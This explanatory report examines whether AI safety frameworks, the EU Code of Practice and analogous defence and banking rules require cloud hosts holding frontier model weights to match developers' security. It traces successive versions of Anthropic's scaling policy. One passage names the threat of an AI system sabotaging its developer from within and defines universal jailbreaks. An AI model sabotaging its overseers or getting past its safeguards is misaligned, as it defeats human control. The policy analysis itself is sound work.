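# How AI Developers' Safety Frameworks and the EU Code of Practice Treat Model Weights Held by Third Parties

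## Who holds frontier model weights besides the developer

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and a large language model has billions of them. Together with a modest amount of code, they make up the whole model, so anyone who obtains a single copy and has enough suitable chips can run it without the developer's permission. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their Claude and GPT models secret, but they do not store them only on their own machines. Both companies sell access to their models through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and Anthropic also sells through Google's. At least some of these deals put a working copy of the weights in a data centre that another company owns and runs. Developers have published policies on how strongly they will protect their weights, and the European Union's code of practice includes security duties. It is often unclear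 whether either requires anyone to protect the cloud company's copy equally well.

### What a thief gets and a customer does not

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, distinguishes a model (the trained network with its weights) from the system built around it, which adds an interface, data pipelines and safety filters. After training, developers guard against misuse mostly through the system, by filtering prompts and answers, keeping logs and closing abusers' accounts. A copy of the weights includes none of these safeguards. It does include the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can remove that habit with further training, for far less than the original training cost. The developer also cannot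 patch a stolen copy or switch it off.

Ordinary customers do not hold the weights. They use the model over an API (application programming interface), sending text to a server and getting text back, while the computation happens on the machines of whoever serves the model. Hurel and colleagues call this black-box access, as opposed to white-box access, which includes the weights. For example, a bank that uses Claude through its Amazon account never receives the weights. It could train an imitation on the model's answers, but the imitation would be a different model, and securing the original model's weights does not prevent this.

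### Hosts, serving partners and contractors

A third-party weight holder is any organisation, other than the developer, whose machines store or run the weights. This is usually a cloud host, a company that owns or operates the data centres where a developer stores, trains or runs its models. A serving partner offers the developer's model to its own customers from its own platform. One company can be both, as Amazon is for much of its Claude business. A serving partner may not hold the weights if its platform only takes orders and passes requests to another organisation's machines.

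Contractors, whether people or firms, may need access to the weights or to the systems that control access to them. A contractor who never stores a copy may still be able to make one with credentials the developer issued. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, pose a similar problem when a test requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals.

Among hosts and serving partners, access to the weights depends only partly on who owns the machines. Whoever operates the serving software loads the weights into memory in usable form, so its engineers normally have some way to reach them. The owner of the machines controls the hardware and the software that divides each machine among customers, so its staff can also reach the weights unless a technical control prevents it. Companies publish a good deal about who operates the serving software but very little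 about who can log in.

### Who runs the machines

The main public arrangements for Claude and for OpenAI's models look like this:

| Offering | Machines | Operator of the serving software | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Both companies' pages |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon; for older workspaces, possibly elsewhere | Anthropic | Anthropic's page |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google | Operator stated; machines inferred |
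| Claude on Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Google | Anthropic | Both companies' pages |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Microsoft | Anthropic | Both companies' pages |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Owner not stated | Anthropic | Anthropic's page |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Trade press |
| OpenAI models in Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Place stated; operator inferred |

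The clearest evidence that a partner has its own copy comes from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, whose Bedrock service runs other companies' models. According to *Data protection*, a page of the Bedrock manual, AWS keeps a separate account for each model provider in each region. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the providers have no access to them. After a provider delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the provider's inference and training software into these accounts. The page mentions only software, but a model cannot run without its weights, which implies that AWS has those too. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists seven regions to which customers can confine their requests: Tokyo, Melbourne, Stockholm, Ireland, Northern Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. A region needs the weights to process requests entirely on its own, so AWS probably holds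 at least one Claude model in each.

It is harder to establish who at AWS could reach those copies. Anthropic advertises "zero operator access" for this version of Bedrock and explains that its own personnel cannot get into the inference infrastructure. AWS uses the same phrase to mean that its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data. Both assurances are useful to a customer worried about its prompts, but neither rules out an AWS employee copying the weights.

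Amazon's other Claude product reverses the roles. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes Anthropic as the operator, with AWS handling login and billing. Anthropic runs inference on AWS infrastructure, but may use machines outside AWS for workspaces created before 18 September 2026. Anthropic calls this arrangement "Anthropic-managed infrastructure", a term that evidently includes rented machines.

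Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a "Hosted on Azure" option and a "Hosted on Anthropic" option for customers of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. Anthropic operates the service in both cases. Microsoft and Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, both confirm this for the Azure option. Only some models in the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines run on Azure machines. The Fable and Mythos lines, including Fable 5.2, which Google Cloud describes as Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, are available only through the "Hosted on Anthropic" option. Based on public information, Microsoft sells Fable through Foundry without hosting it for that purpose. However, the "Anthropic infrastructure" behind that option may well belong to a cloud provider, and the owner of the machines is not public.

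Google also sells Claude in two forms. Google operates one of them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. The other is "Anthropic managed", but Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* says its inference also runs on Google Cloud, so Google is the host in both cases. These product pages for buyers specify who processes the customer's data, but not which employees can log in to the machines.

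Customers who buy directly from Anthropic probably depend on the same hosts. The company lists AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as infrastructure providers that receive data across all its products, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. The list covers customers' data, so it is an inference that the weights are on the same machines, but it would be odd to send prompts to a cloud's computing infrastructure and run the model elsewhere.

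Less is documented about who holds OpenAI's weights. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, reports that Microsoft operates the inference for OpenAI's models on Azure, in contrast to Claude. That would make Microsoft both host and serving partner, but this is a journalist's description, not Microsoft's. OpenAI later announced its models on AWS, first as a limited preview. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) dates their general release to a month after OpenAI revised its exclusive cloud arrangement with Microsoft. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the flagship model's release in September. Amazon states that all inference for the agent service it built with OpenAI runs on Bedrock. If the Bedrock manual's account of deep copies holds for every provider, as its wording suggests, AWS has OpenAI's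 weights in accounts that OpenAI cannot access, though neither company has described the arrangement that way.

### Locking out the machine's owner

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to work on them in decrypted form, and whoever controls the machine can ordinarily read its memory. Confidential computing uses hardware features to keep memory encrypted or isolated while a program runs, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it.

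The developer still needs evidence that the remote machine is in that state, which attestation provides. As the machine starts, a security chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads, then signs the fingerprints with a key that outsiders can verify belongs to genuine hardware. A key server compares the fingerprints with the expected values and releases the key to the encrypted weights only if they match. If an administrator loads an altered program, the fingerprint changes and the weights stay locked. The write-up *AWS re:Invent 2025* describes two AWS engineers demonstrating roughly this sequence at the company's 2025 conference, with model owners among the intended users.

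In *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, AWS claims to use attestation in the newer of Bedrock's two serving engines, with signed measurements from its security chip backing the services that handle model weights. This is the most specific public statement by a host about the protection of other companies' weights in the arrangements above. Attestation identifies the software but cannot show that it is free of flaws. Somebody also has to check the measurements against the right values. If AWS supplies the chip, runs the key server and does the checking, the developer is still trusting AWS, although a single dishonest employee would face more obstacles. In slides on its Nitro hardware, AWS (2026) points to a 2023 outside review of its security claims and to a newer component whose isolation of customers it has verified mathematically. This evidence supports AWS's claims about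 the underlying system but does not show how AWS has set up the machines that hold Claude or GPT. Anthropic notes that Bedrock serves Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only on its other endpoint, outside Mantle, so AWS's claim about Mantle does not cover those two models.

### The RAND security levels

The usual scale for comparing a partner's protection with the developer's comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that the defences can probably stop.

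| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as a lone hobbyist or someone spraying known attacks at many targets |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state intelligence agencies and comparable groups |
| SL5 | Operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

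Ranking security by attacker rather than by control makes it easier to compare a cloud host with a developer, because the two seldom have the same controls but can still aim to stop the same people. It also shows why multiple copies are a problem. If the developer guards its own copy of the weights at SL3 and a partner guards another at SL2, a criminal syndicate will target the partner's copy, so the weights are in practice protected only at SL2. RAND's scale adds insiders at SL3. That category easily fits a developer's own employees, but whether it includes a cloud host's staff is disputed in Anthropic's case.

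### Safety frameworks and the EU Code

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safety and security measures. For example, a framework may require stronger protection of a model's weights if tests show that the model could help a novice build a biological weapon. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and developers began to publish frameworks voluntarily that September. Sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks, eleven of which include security for weights. The large cloud hosts have frameworks too, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind are among the twelve as developers of their own models. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires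 large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Developers still decide much of the content, so the wording on partners matters.

The EU's counterpart is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025. Signing is optional. The Code gives companies that sign it, called Signatories, a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and other developers can show compliance by other means. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises the duties of Signatories, who must adopt a framework, submit a Model Report on risks and safeguards before release, and protect the model against unauthorised access until they publish the weights or retire the model. The Code calls weights "model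 parameters". According to the Future of Life Institute, the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them a year later. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office their unredacted frameworks, but they need publish only a summary, and only where publication helps to reduce risk.

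## How to test whether a text requires equivalent protection from partners

A safety framework requires equivalent protection if the developer must make sure that every other holder of the weights can stop the same attackers as the developer can, even if the holder uses different controls. A framework may spread the answer over several passages, so it helps to ask five questions about place, people, standard, proof and consequence. The answers have to come from the framework's text. A blog post about cloud security shows what the developer claims to do, but the developer could stop doing it without breaking its framework.

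### The five questions

Place is about whether the duty follows the weights or covers only the developer's own systems. "We protect the weights wherever anyone stores or runs them" covers a cloud host's data centre, while "we protect our internal systems" probably doesn't. "Our infrastructure" is unclear unless the text defines it, because it could mean only the machines a developer owns or also include those it rents, as "Anthropic-managed infrastructure" does.

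One test is whether the text includes the partner and its staff among the attackers the developer must stop. A framework could include them ("insiders include employees of any company that hosts the weights"), exclude them ("we do not aim to stop attacks by our cloud providers"), or promise protection against "insiders" without defining the word. A careful text would also distinguish a rogue employee from the partner company itself, because a developer might guard against a dishonest technician at its host but accept the risk that the host's management decides to take the weights.

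The verb is usually the best guide to the standard a text sets for partners. If the developer must "ensure" that a partner can stop the same attackers as the developer, the text requires equivalent protection. If the partner needs only "appropriate security" or a common industry certificate, the requirement may be weaker. It is hard to tell by how much, because a certificate typically covers a list of controls and not a type of attacker. If the developer only "assesses" its partners, the partners don't have to reach any particular level of security.

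Proof covers who checks the partner's security, how they check it, and who sees the result. The check could be an outside audit, attestation (cryptographic proof of what software a machine is running) or simply the partner's word. "An independent auditor tests every host each year and reports to the developer and the regulator" covers all three. If the report goes only to the developer, the check may well improve security, but outsiders still have to trust the developer's account of the result.

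The last question is whether the text requires the developer to withhold or remove the weights if the partner falls short. "We will not send weights to a host that has not passed, and will remove them from one that fails" creates that duty, while "We may end the contract" only gives the developer an option. Withholding weights is safer than removing them later, because a developer can't easily confirm that a former host has deleted every copy.

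### A US defence clause

Defence contractors also keep sensitive information on other companies' machines. The US defence department covers this in its contracts with *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a clause from the DFARS, the department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The clause protects certain unclassified but sensitive information, such as engineering drawings with a military use.

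The clause is explicit about where it applies, covering any unclassified system "owned, or operated by or for, a contractor" that processes, stores or transmits the information. The words "or for" extend it to machines that another company runs on the contractor's behalf.

The clause then sets separate terms for subcontractors and cloud providers. A contractor must copy the whole clause into any subcontract that involves the protected information, changing only the names of the parties. This flow-down duty is part of the copied text, so subcontractors must bind their own subcontractors in the same way. By default, everyone in the chain must follow NIST SP 800-171, a federal list of security requirements.

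To use an outside cloud provider, the contractor must "require and ensure" that the provider meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, a US government security baseline for cloud services. The provider must also follow the clause's rules on reporting incidents, preserving evidence and giving investigators access. The contractor is responsible for whether the provider meets these requirements, and sending it a questionnaire would not be enough.

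A contractor can also ask to replace a NIST requirement with an "equally effective" measure, but the department's chief information officer decides whether the measure qualifies. A weights policy that lets partners use different controls needs a similar judge, because the developer and the host both have a commercial interest in finding the host's controls good enough.

The clause is less helpful on which people to guard against. It counts disclosure to "unauthorized persons" as a compromise, which could include disclosure to a curious administrator at the cloud provider, but it doesn't mention the provider's staff. Its standards are lists of controls, so the contractor doesn't have to work out which attackers those controls would stop.

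Most of the proof the clause itself requires comes after an incident. The contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovery, keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and let the department examine equipment on request. Routine checks come from a separate programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its second phase, which was due on 10 November 2026 but has been suspended, would have made an independent assessment a condition of winning contracts that involve this kind of information, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026).

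The department suspended that phase in July, largely over cost. It cited an estimate of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessor, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2, DOD CIO Says More*. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also argued that compliance is only a check at one point in time and "doesn't equal security". That is a fair criticism of yearly audits, but self-assessments have the same weakness and add a conflict of interest.

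If a contractor cannot ensure that a cloud provider meets the standard, it must in effect keep the information elsewhere, because using that provider would breach the clause. The contractor bears the penalty for a breach. In March 2025, MORSECORP settled claims that it had billed the government while failing to meet the required security terms. It admitted that it had not ensured that the company hosting its email met the cloud standard, according to JD Supra (2025). MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in the settlement, which also resolved a whistleblower's lawsuit, according to the Department of Justice.

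Flow-down also has drawbacks. At a congressional hearing in November 2026, covered in MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the co-owner of a manufacturing firm warned that specialist suppliers, such as heat treaters, might drop out because they cannot meet the requirements. Witnesses also complained that officials mark too much information as sensitive. Neither objection applies much to AI weights at a cloud host, because a developer knows which files are its weights, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft can afford an auditor. The objections might apply more to a small contractor.

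### The EU's rules for banks' technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets security rules for banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, as EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* explains. Articles 28 to 30 cover these companies' contracts with technology suppliers. Under these articles, a financial firm remains "fully responsible" for its legal duties even when a supplier runs its systems.

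DORA requires every technology contract to name the regions or countries where the supplier will provide the service and keep the data, and the supplier must give notice before changing these locations. The firm must also keep a register of all its technology contracts and show it to the regulator on request. The equivalent for AI weights would be a list of every host and region that has a copy.

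The standard is looser than the American one. A firm may contract only with suppliers that comply with "appropriate information security standards". Where the supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must also give "due consideration" to whether the supplier uses the most up-to-date and highest-quality standards. A bank could consider this and still choose a supplier that doesn't use them. Like the defence clause, Articles 28 to 30 do not specify whether the supplier's own staff count as attackers, so a weights policy based on either rule would need to add that part.

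DORA has much stronger requirements for proof. For critical or important functions, the contract must give the firm, any auditor it appoints and the regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The firm decides in advance how often to audit, based on the risk. The supplier must also take part in the firm's threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers. However, if an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. A cloud host whose customers share machines could easily invoke this exception, and the quality of the proof would then depend on the alternative the parties agree on.

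Under Article 28, the firm must be able to end the contract if a supplier commits a significant breach or shows weaknesses in how it keeps data confidential, but it is not obliged to do so. For critical functions, the firm also needs a tested plan for moving its data and services elsewhere, because a company that cannot operate without its supplier would struggle to use its right to leave. An AI developer that depends on one cloud provider for much of its computing power would be in the same position.

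Later articles let EU supervisors inspect the most critical suppliers directly. A supplier that refuses them information, inspections or follow-up reports risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. Supervisors cannot impose this penalty on a supplier for ignoring their security recommendations.

### Three invented clauses and two hosts

Suppose a developer's security standard is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. The developer keeps copies of its weights with two cloud hosts, Alder and Birch. Outside auditors have confirmed that Alder meets the standard. Birch can stop ordinary hackers but not criminal groups, and any of its administrators could copy the weights unnoticed. The table applies the five questions to three invented clauses, any one of which might appear in the developer's framework.

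| Question | "We secure our systems" | "We review vendors" | "Partners must meet this standard, checked yearly, or lose the weights" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Unclear whether rented machines are "our systems" | Vendors, but with no duty tied to the weights | Every partner that holds the weights |
| People | Host's staff not mentioned | Host's staff not mentioned | Host's staff included only if the standard counts them as insiders |
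| Standard | None for hosts, unless their machines are "our systems" | None; the developer only has to look | The developer's own |
| Proof | None | A review by an unstated method, with no duty to share the result | A yearly check by someone unnamed, with no duty to share the result |
| Consequence | None | None | The partner loses the weights |

Whether "We secure our systems" covers weights held by a host depends on what "our" means. If it covers only machines the developer owns, as the developer could reasonably argue, the clause applies to neither host and the developer can leave its weights with both. If it also covers rented machines, as critics could reasonably argue, the copy at Birch breaches the clause, but the copy at Alder does not.

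"We review vendors" is clearer but requires very little. The developer could keep that promise by reviewing both hosts, recording that Birch cannot stop a criminal group, and leaving the weights where they are.

Under the partner clause, Alder keeps the weights and Birch must improve or lose them. This clause is the only one of the three that plainly requires equivalent protection, but it has two gaps. Birch might pass by filling in its own questionnaire, or by arguing that "insiders" means the developer's employees. The developer could close both by requiring an outside auditor to do the checking and to treat each partner's staff as possible attackers.

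Alder's security is equally good in all three cases. A host can protect weights very well even when a framework does not require it to, so evidence about the host cannot show what the framework requires.

### Two common misreadings

A framework that does not mention cloud hosts does not necessarily exempt them. A general promise to protect the weights may cover hosts without naming them, and a private contract may require more than any published text. Similarly, in American defence contracting, some main contractors' subcontracts may still have required outside assessments after the department dropped its own demand for them, according to Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026). In a survey by Redspin, a company that employs certified assessors, only 23.3% of main contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, while 39.5% were still deciding,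 according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026).

A text exempts partners only if it states the exemption explicitly, as in "this standard does not apply to our cloud providers". If it states neither an exemption nor a requirement, a reader can conclude only that the text doesn't show a requirement. That silence is poor evidence either that partners are exempt or that a strict private contract binds them.

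The opposite mistake is to assume that someone checks compliance with a general duty. In the US, for example, the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation* (2026) directs officials to remove the suspended assessment requirements from contracts but keeps the underlying duty to comply with the NIST standard. Contractors can now mostly assess their own compliance, alongside what National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) describes as "select government-led assessments".

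A contractual security duty can go unchecked for years. In November 2026 two related defence contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle claims that they had neglected the security terms of their contracts between 2018 and 2024, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government alleged that for about twenty months they had stored protected documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the required standard. It also alleged that consultants had told them in 2018 that dozens of controls were missing, which would have earned a score of −59 on a scale where full compliance is 110. The companies did not admit liability, and the government did not identify a particular breach. The case came from a lawsuit by their former director of cybersecurity, who had inside knowledge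 that an outsider could not have got from reading the contracts.

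## What Anthropic's policy says about partners' environments

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Until early 2026, the policy required Anthropic to document how its more dangerous models would meet the same security criteria in a partner's environment as in its own. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the version in force, has no such clause, but it includes a promise to maintain existing protections, which may preserve part of the old requirement.

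The older requirement appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May 2025. This version groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a Deployment Standard to guard against misuse and a Security Standard to guard against theft of the weights. ASL-2 is the default. Anthropic must move a model to ASL-3 once it can no longer rule out certain capabilities, such as significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon.

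### Attackers and insiders in version 2.2

Section 4.2 defines the ASL-3 Security Standard by type of attacker, much as RAND's scale does. Anthropic must be highly protected against hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees", and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It doesn't have to stop state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or the roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks on undiscovered software flaws. Anthropic excludes these attackers because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm they can do.

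Footnote 11 greatly narrows the protection against employees. Anthropic promises "robust controls" only against basic insiders, and the standard excludes sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the footnote defines it by access, not skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. An unskilled engineer who can request an hour on a server running Claude is therefore a sophisticated insider, while a recruiter without such access is a basic insider even if they try to steal Claude with advanced malware.

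Neither the list nor the footnote specifies whose employees count as insiders. Suppose a technician at a cloud host can log in to a machine running Claude. If "insider" includes the host's staff, the technician is a sophisticated insider and the standard doesn't cover him. If it means only Anthropic's own staff, he is an outside attacker, and the standard covers him only if he fits another group on the list, such as a corporate espionage team. Counting a partner's staff as insiders usually strengthens a security standard, but here it means the standard doesn't cover those who can reach the weights. This question is in dispute, and whether Anthropic met its standard at its cloud hosts depends partly on the answer.

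Where version 2.2 is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, and aims to clarify the wording in the next update. This is normal for an internal policy, but it means that Anthropic interprets the extent of its own commitments.

### The partner clause

Anthropic must meet four criteria to show that it satisfies the ASL-3 Security Standard. The first three cover modelling the threats, aligning with industry security frameworks, and planning audits. The fourth requires Anthropic to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", even if it deploys them in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The Deployment Standard has an identical clause for protections against misuse.

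This comes close to a requirement for equivalent protection, because the same criteria apply even if the partner uses different controls. "Document" is weaker than "ensure", since a company could document a plan and never carry it out. However, Anthropic has to document how the models will meet the criteria, so a report that a partner falls short would not be enough. Anthropic also can't pass the whole assessment without this documentation, and if it can't pass, it must restrict deployment and further training.

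It is less clear how "the criteria above" apply at another company. One of them is an expectation that 5–10% of employees will work on security or related tasks. That makes sense for an AI developer but not for Amazon, most of whose employees have nothing to do with Claude. Version 2.2 leaves Anthropic to decide which criteria carry over and in what form.

The word "deployed" plainly covers the copy of Claude that Amazon runs in Bedrock, but it may not cover a copy that Anthropic only stores or trains on rented machines. This gap may not matter much, because the main standard requires protection against theft of the weights wherever they are held. It would be hard to argue that the standard excludes Anthropic's training cluster in a building owned by Google.

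The audit criterion requires audit plans, which Anthropic expects to include independent checks of its threat modelling, sample audits of its controls, and tests by outside experts who imitate attackers. Read together with the partner clause, the criterion should also produce some plan for auditing partners. Management receives the audit findings. Anthropic must also write a Safeguards Report for its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the company has met the standard. The report then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic publishes a summary. An outside firm reviews Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but it checks only whether the company followed the policy's procedures. The firm could therefore confirm that Anthropic had documented a partner's security without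 judging whether that security was adequate.

### Suppliers, contracts and deletion

Models below the ASL-3 thresholds have weaker protection. The ASL-2 Security Standard is meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, and it requires Anthropic to regularly review vendors and suppliers "to ensure that they meet security standards". This is stronger than a promise only to review them, because a supplier can fail to meet the standards. But the policy doesn't name those standards, so a supplier could pass by meeting lower standards than Anthropic's own. Anthropic must also limit storage of the weights to approved, restricted systems. It could presumably approve a host's systems, but the policy doesn't give the criteria for approval.

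The Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts for consistency with the policy. Version 2.2 defines these as "deployment partnerships", which would include Anthropic's agreements with serving partners such as Amazon. A contract that let a partner hold the weights without meeting the ASL-3 criteria should fail that review, but the policy doesn't require the officer to block the contract or publish the result. Nor does it require contracts to bind the partner to the ASL-3 criteria or let Anthropic inspect the partner's systems. It leaves such terms to private negotiation, whereas the American defence clause sets them for subcontractors directly.

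Under Section 6.2, if a model needs ASL-3 protection that Anthropic can't immediately provide, Anthropic may use interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as moving the weights to a single-purpose, isolated network. If no interim measure is good enough, it must delete the weights. It must also stop training models of similar or greater capability until it has implemented the Security Standard. Anthropic expects it will rarely need to delete weights.

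The section doesn't mention partners, but it would apply indirectly if a partner hosting the model could not meet the criteria. Anthropic could not then satisfy the partner clause, so it could not show that it met the standard and would have to restrict the model. It would presumably do this by fixing or removing that partner's copy, since deleting every copy of Claude would be out of proportion to a problem at one data centre.

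However, Anthropic may lower its own requirements if another developer passes a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Partners' obligations would also become weaker, because the partner clause sets no separate standard.

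### The change of May 2025

Version 2.2 introduced the exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, the company promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The partner clause was the same in both versions.

An engineer with legitimate access who sells the weights to a criminal group was probably in scope under the footnote in version 2.1, because he was not working for a state, but his access alone puts him out of scope under the footnote in version 2.2. The change also affected partners, because they only have to meet the same criteria as Anthropic, so Anthropic no longer had a reason under the policy to demand that a host stop these insiders.

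Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time eight days later, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic therefore narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic calls the amendment "a minor revision" on its policy page and, in a later post about the EU Code, describes it as a clarification based on a deeper understanding of the threats. The timing doesn't show that the change was wrong, but "clarification" understates the removal of a group of attackers that the earlier text appeared to include.

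Anthropic explains its reasoning in the changelog. The biological and other weapons threats behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic considers this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It adds that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they don't significantly affect the risk. For the threshold on automating AI research, the main concern is that an AI system might sabotage the company from within, which generally doesn't require stolen weights.

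This argument is reasonable if a thief keeps the model or sells it to one buyer. It is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because one theft would then let anyone with enough chips run the model without safeguards. The argument also depends on there being few possible thieves. Each additional host adds staff who can reach machines that run Claude, and the changelog refers only to "employees", without specifying whether Anthropic counted the hosts' staff.

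### The controls Anthropic reported at partners

In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company describes how it implemented the standard for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed ASL-3, but it couldn't rule this out and applied the standard as a precaution. The report includes a table that matches each criterion to Anthropic's measures. For the partner clause, the entry is that partners "must implement equivalent security controls", including:

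- multi-factor authentication and role-based access;
- code review by more than one person, and checks that nobody has altered the software;
- logical separation, meaning software barriers between systems that share hardware;
- protections against insider threats, and approval before anyone gets access to a model deployment;
- audit logs and penetration testing.

This is the strongest statement Anthropic has made about partners in these documents. The words "must" and "equivalent" would suit a policy, but they appear in a report on what Anthropic had done, not in the policy itself. The report doesn't explain whether the obligation comes from contracts, who checks the partners, or whether each of them had passed. The certificates and outside audits it describes are for Anthropic's own security programme.

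Anthropic considered attacks on its hosts. Its list of attack routes includes attacks on cloud infrastructure providers, poorly configured cloud services, and weaknesses in third-party services. This went further than the non-binding outline of seventeen planned security controls that Anthropic published in October 2024. The outline's cloud item concerned mistakes in configuring cloud services, and none of its items dealt with security inside the cloud provider.

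The partner list omits one of Anthropic's more unusual controls, a limit on how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights on the company's own systems. A large model takes a long time to copy through a narrow connection, so a thief is more likely to be caught before finishing. The list begins with "including", so it may be incomplete, and hosts may have similar limits. The omission is still notable in a list of equivalent protections, because Anthropic calls this control experimental and gives it more space than any other.

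The report also shows that the standard excludes some people whom Anthropic's controls address. Any Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires. Anyone who can make such a request is a sophisticated insider under footnote 11. Anthropic therefore has some defence against these employees, but its policy doesn't require that defence to stop them. The partner list also includes approval controls, but the report doesn't explain whether a host's engineer needs a second person's approval.

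### The rewrite of 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, has no section for an ASL-3 Security Standard in its table of contents. The partner clause almost certainly disappeared in that version, because it is absent from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the changelog for the updates in between doesn't mention removing it. The list of in-scope attackers, the definitions of insiders and the duty to delete weights are also gone.

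Anthropic explains the rewrite by arguing that the overall danger depends on every developer, a reason unrelated to partners. If it paused while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 3.4 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

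For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It lists several safeguards against misuse but describes the security measures only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". The details may change, but the measures must remain at least as robust.

This promise arguably preserves the partner requirement. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its ASL-3 protections included equivalent controls at partners, so dropping those controls would weaken the protections. This is probably the best reading, but it treats a table in that 2025 report as part of the current policy. Anthropic could reply that "our ASL-3 protections" means only the measures on its own systems. A footnote also describes the company's plans in this part of the policy as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, not as separate plans.

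Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are more demanding than its own plans. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the level meant to protect against routine state operations. Its own plan for those models is protection at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic's recommendation is also for developers to make a strong argument that theft of the weights won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. To hold, that argument would have to cover every copy, including those at cloud hosts, but Anthropic doesn't mention hosts in either its plans or its recommendations.

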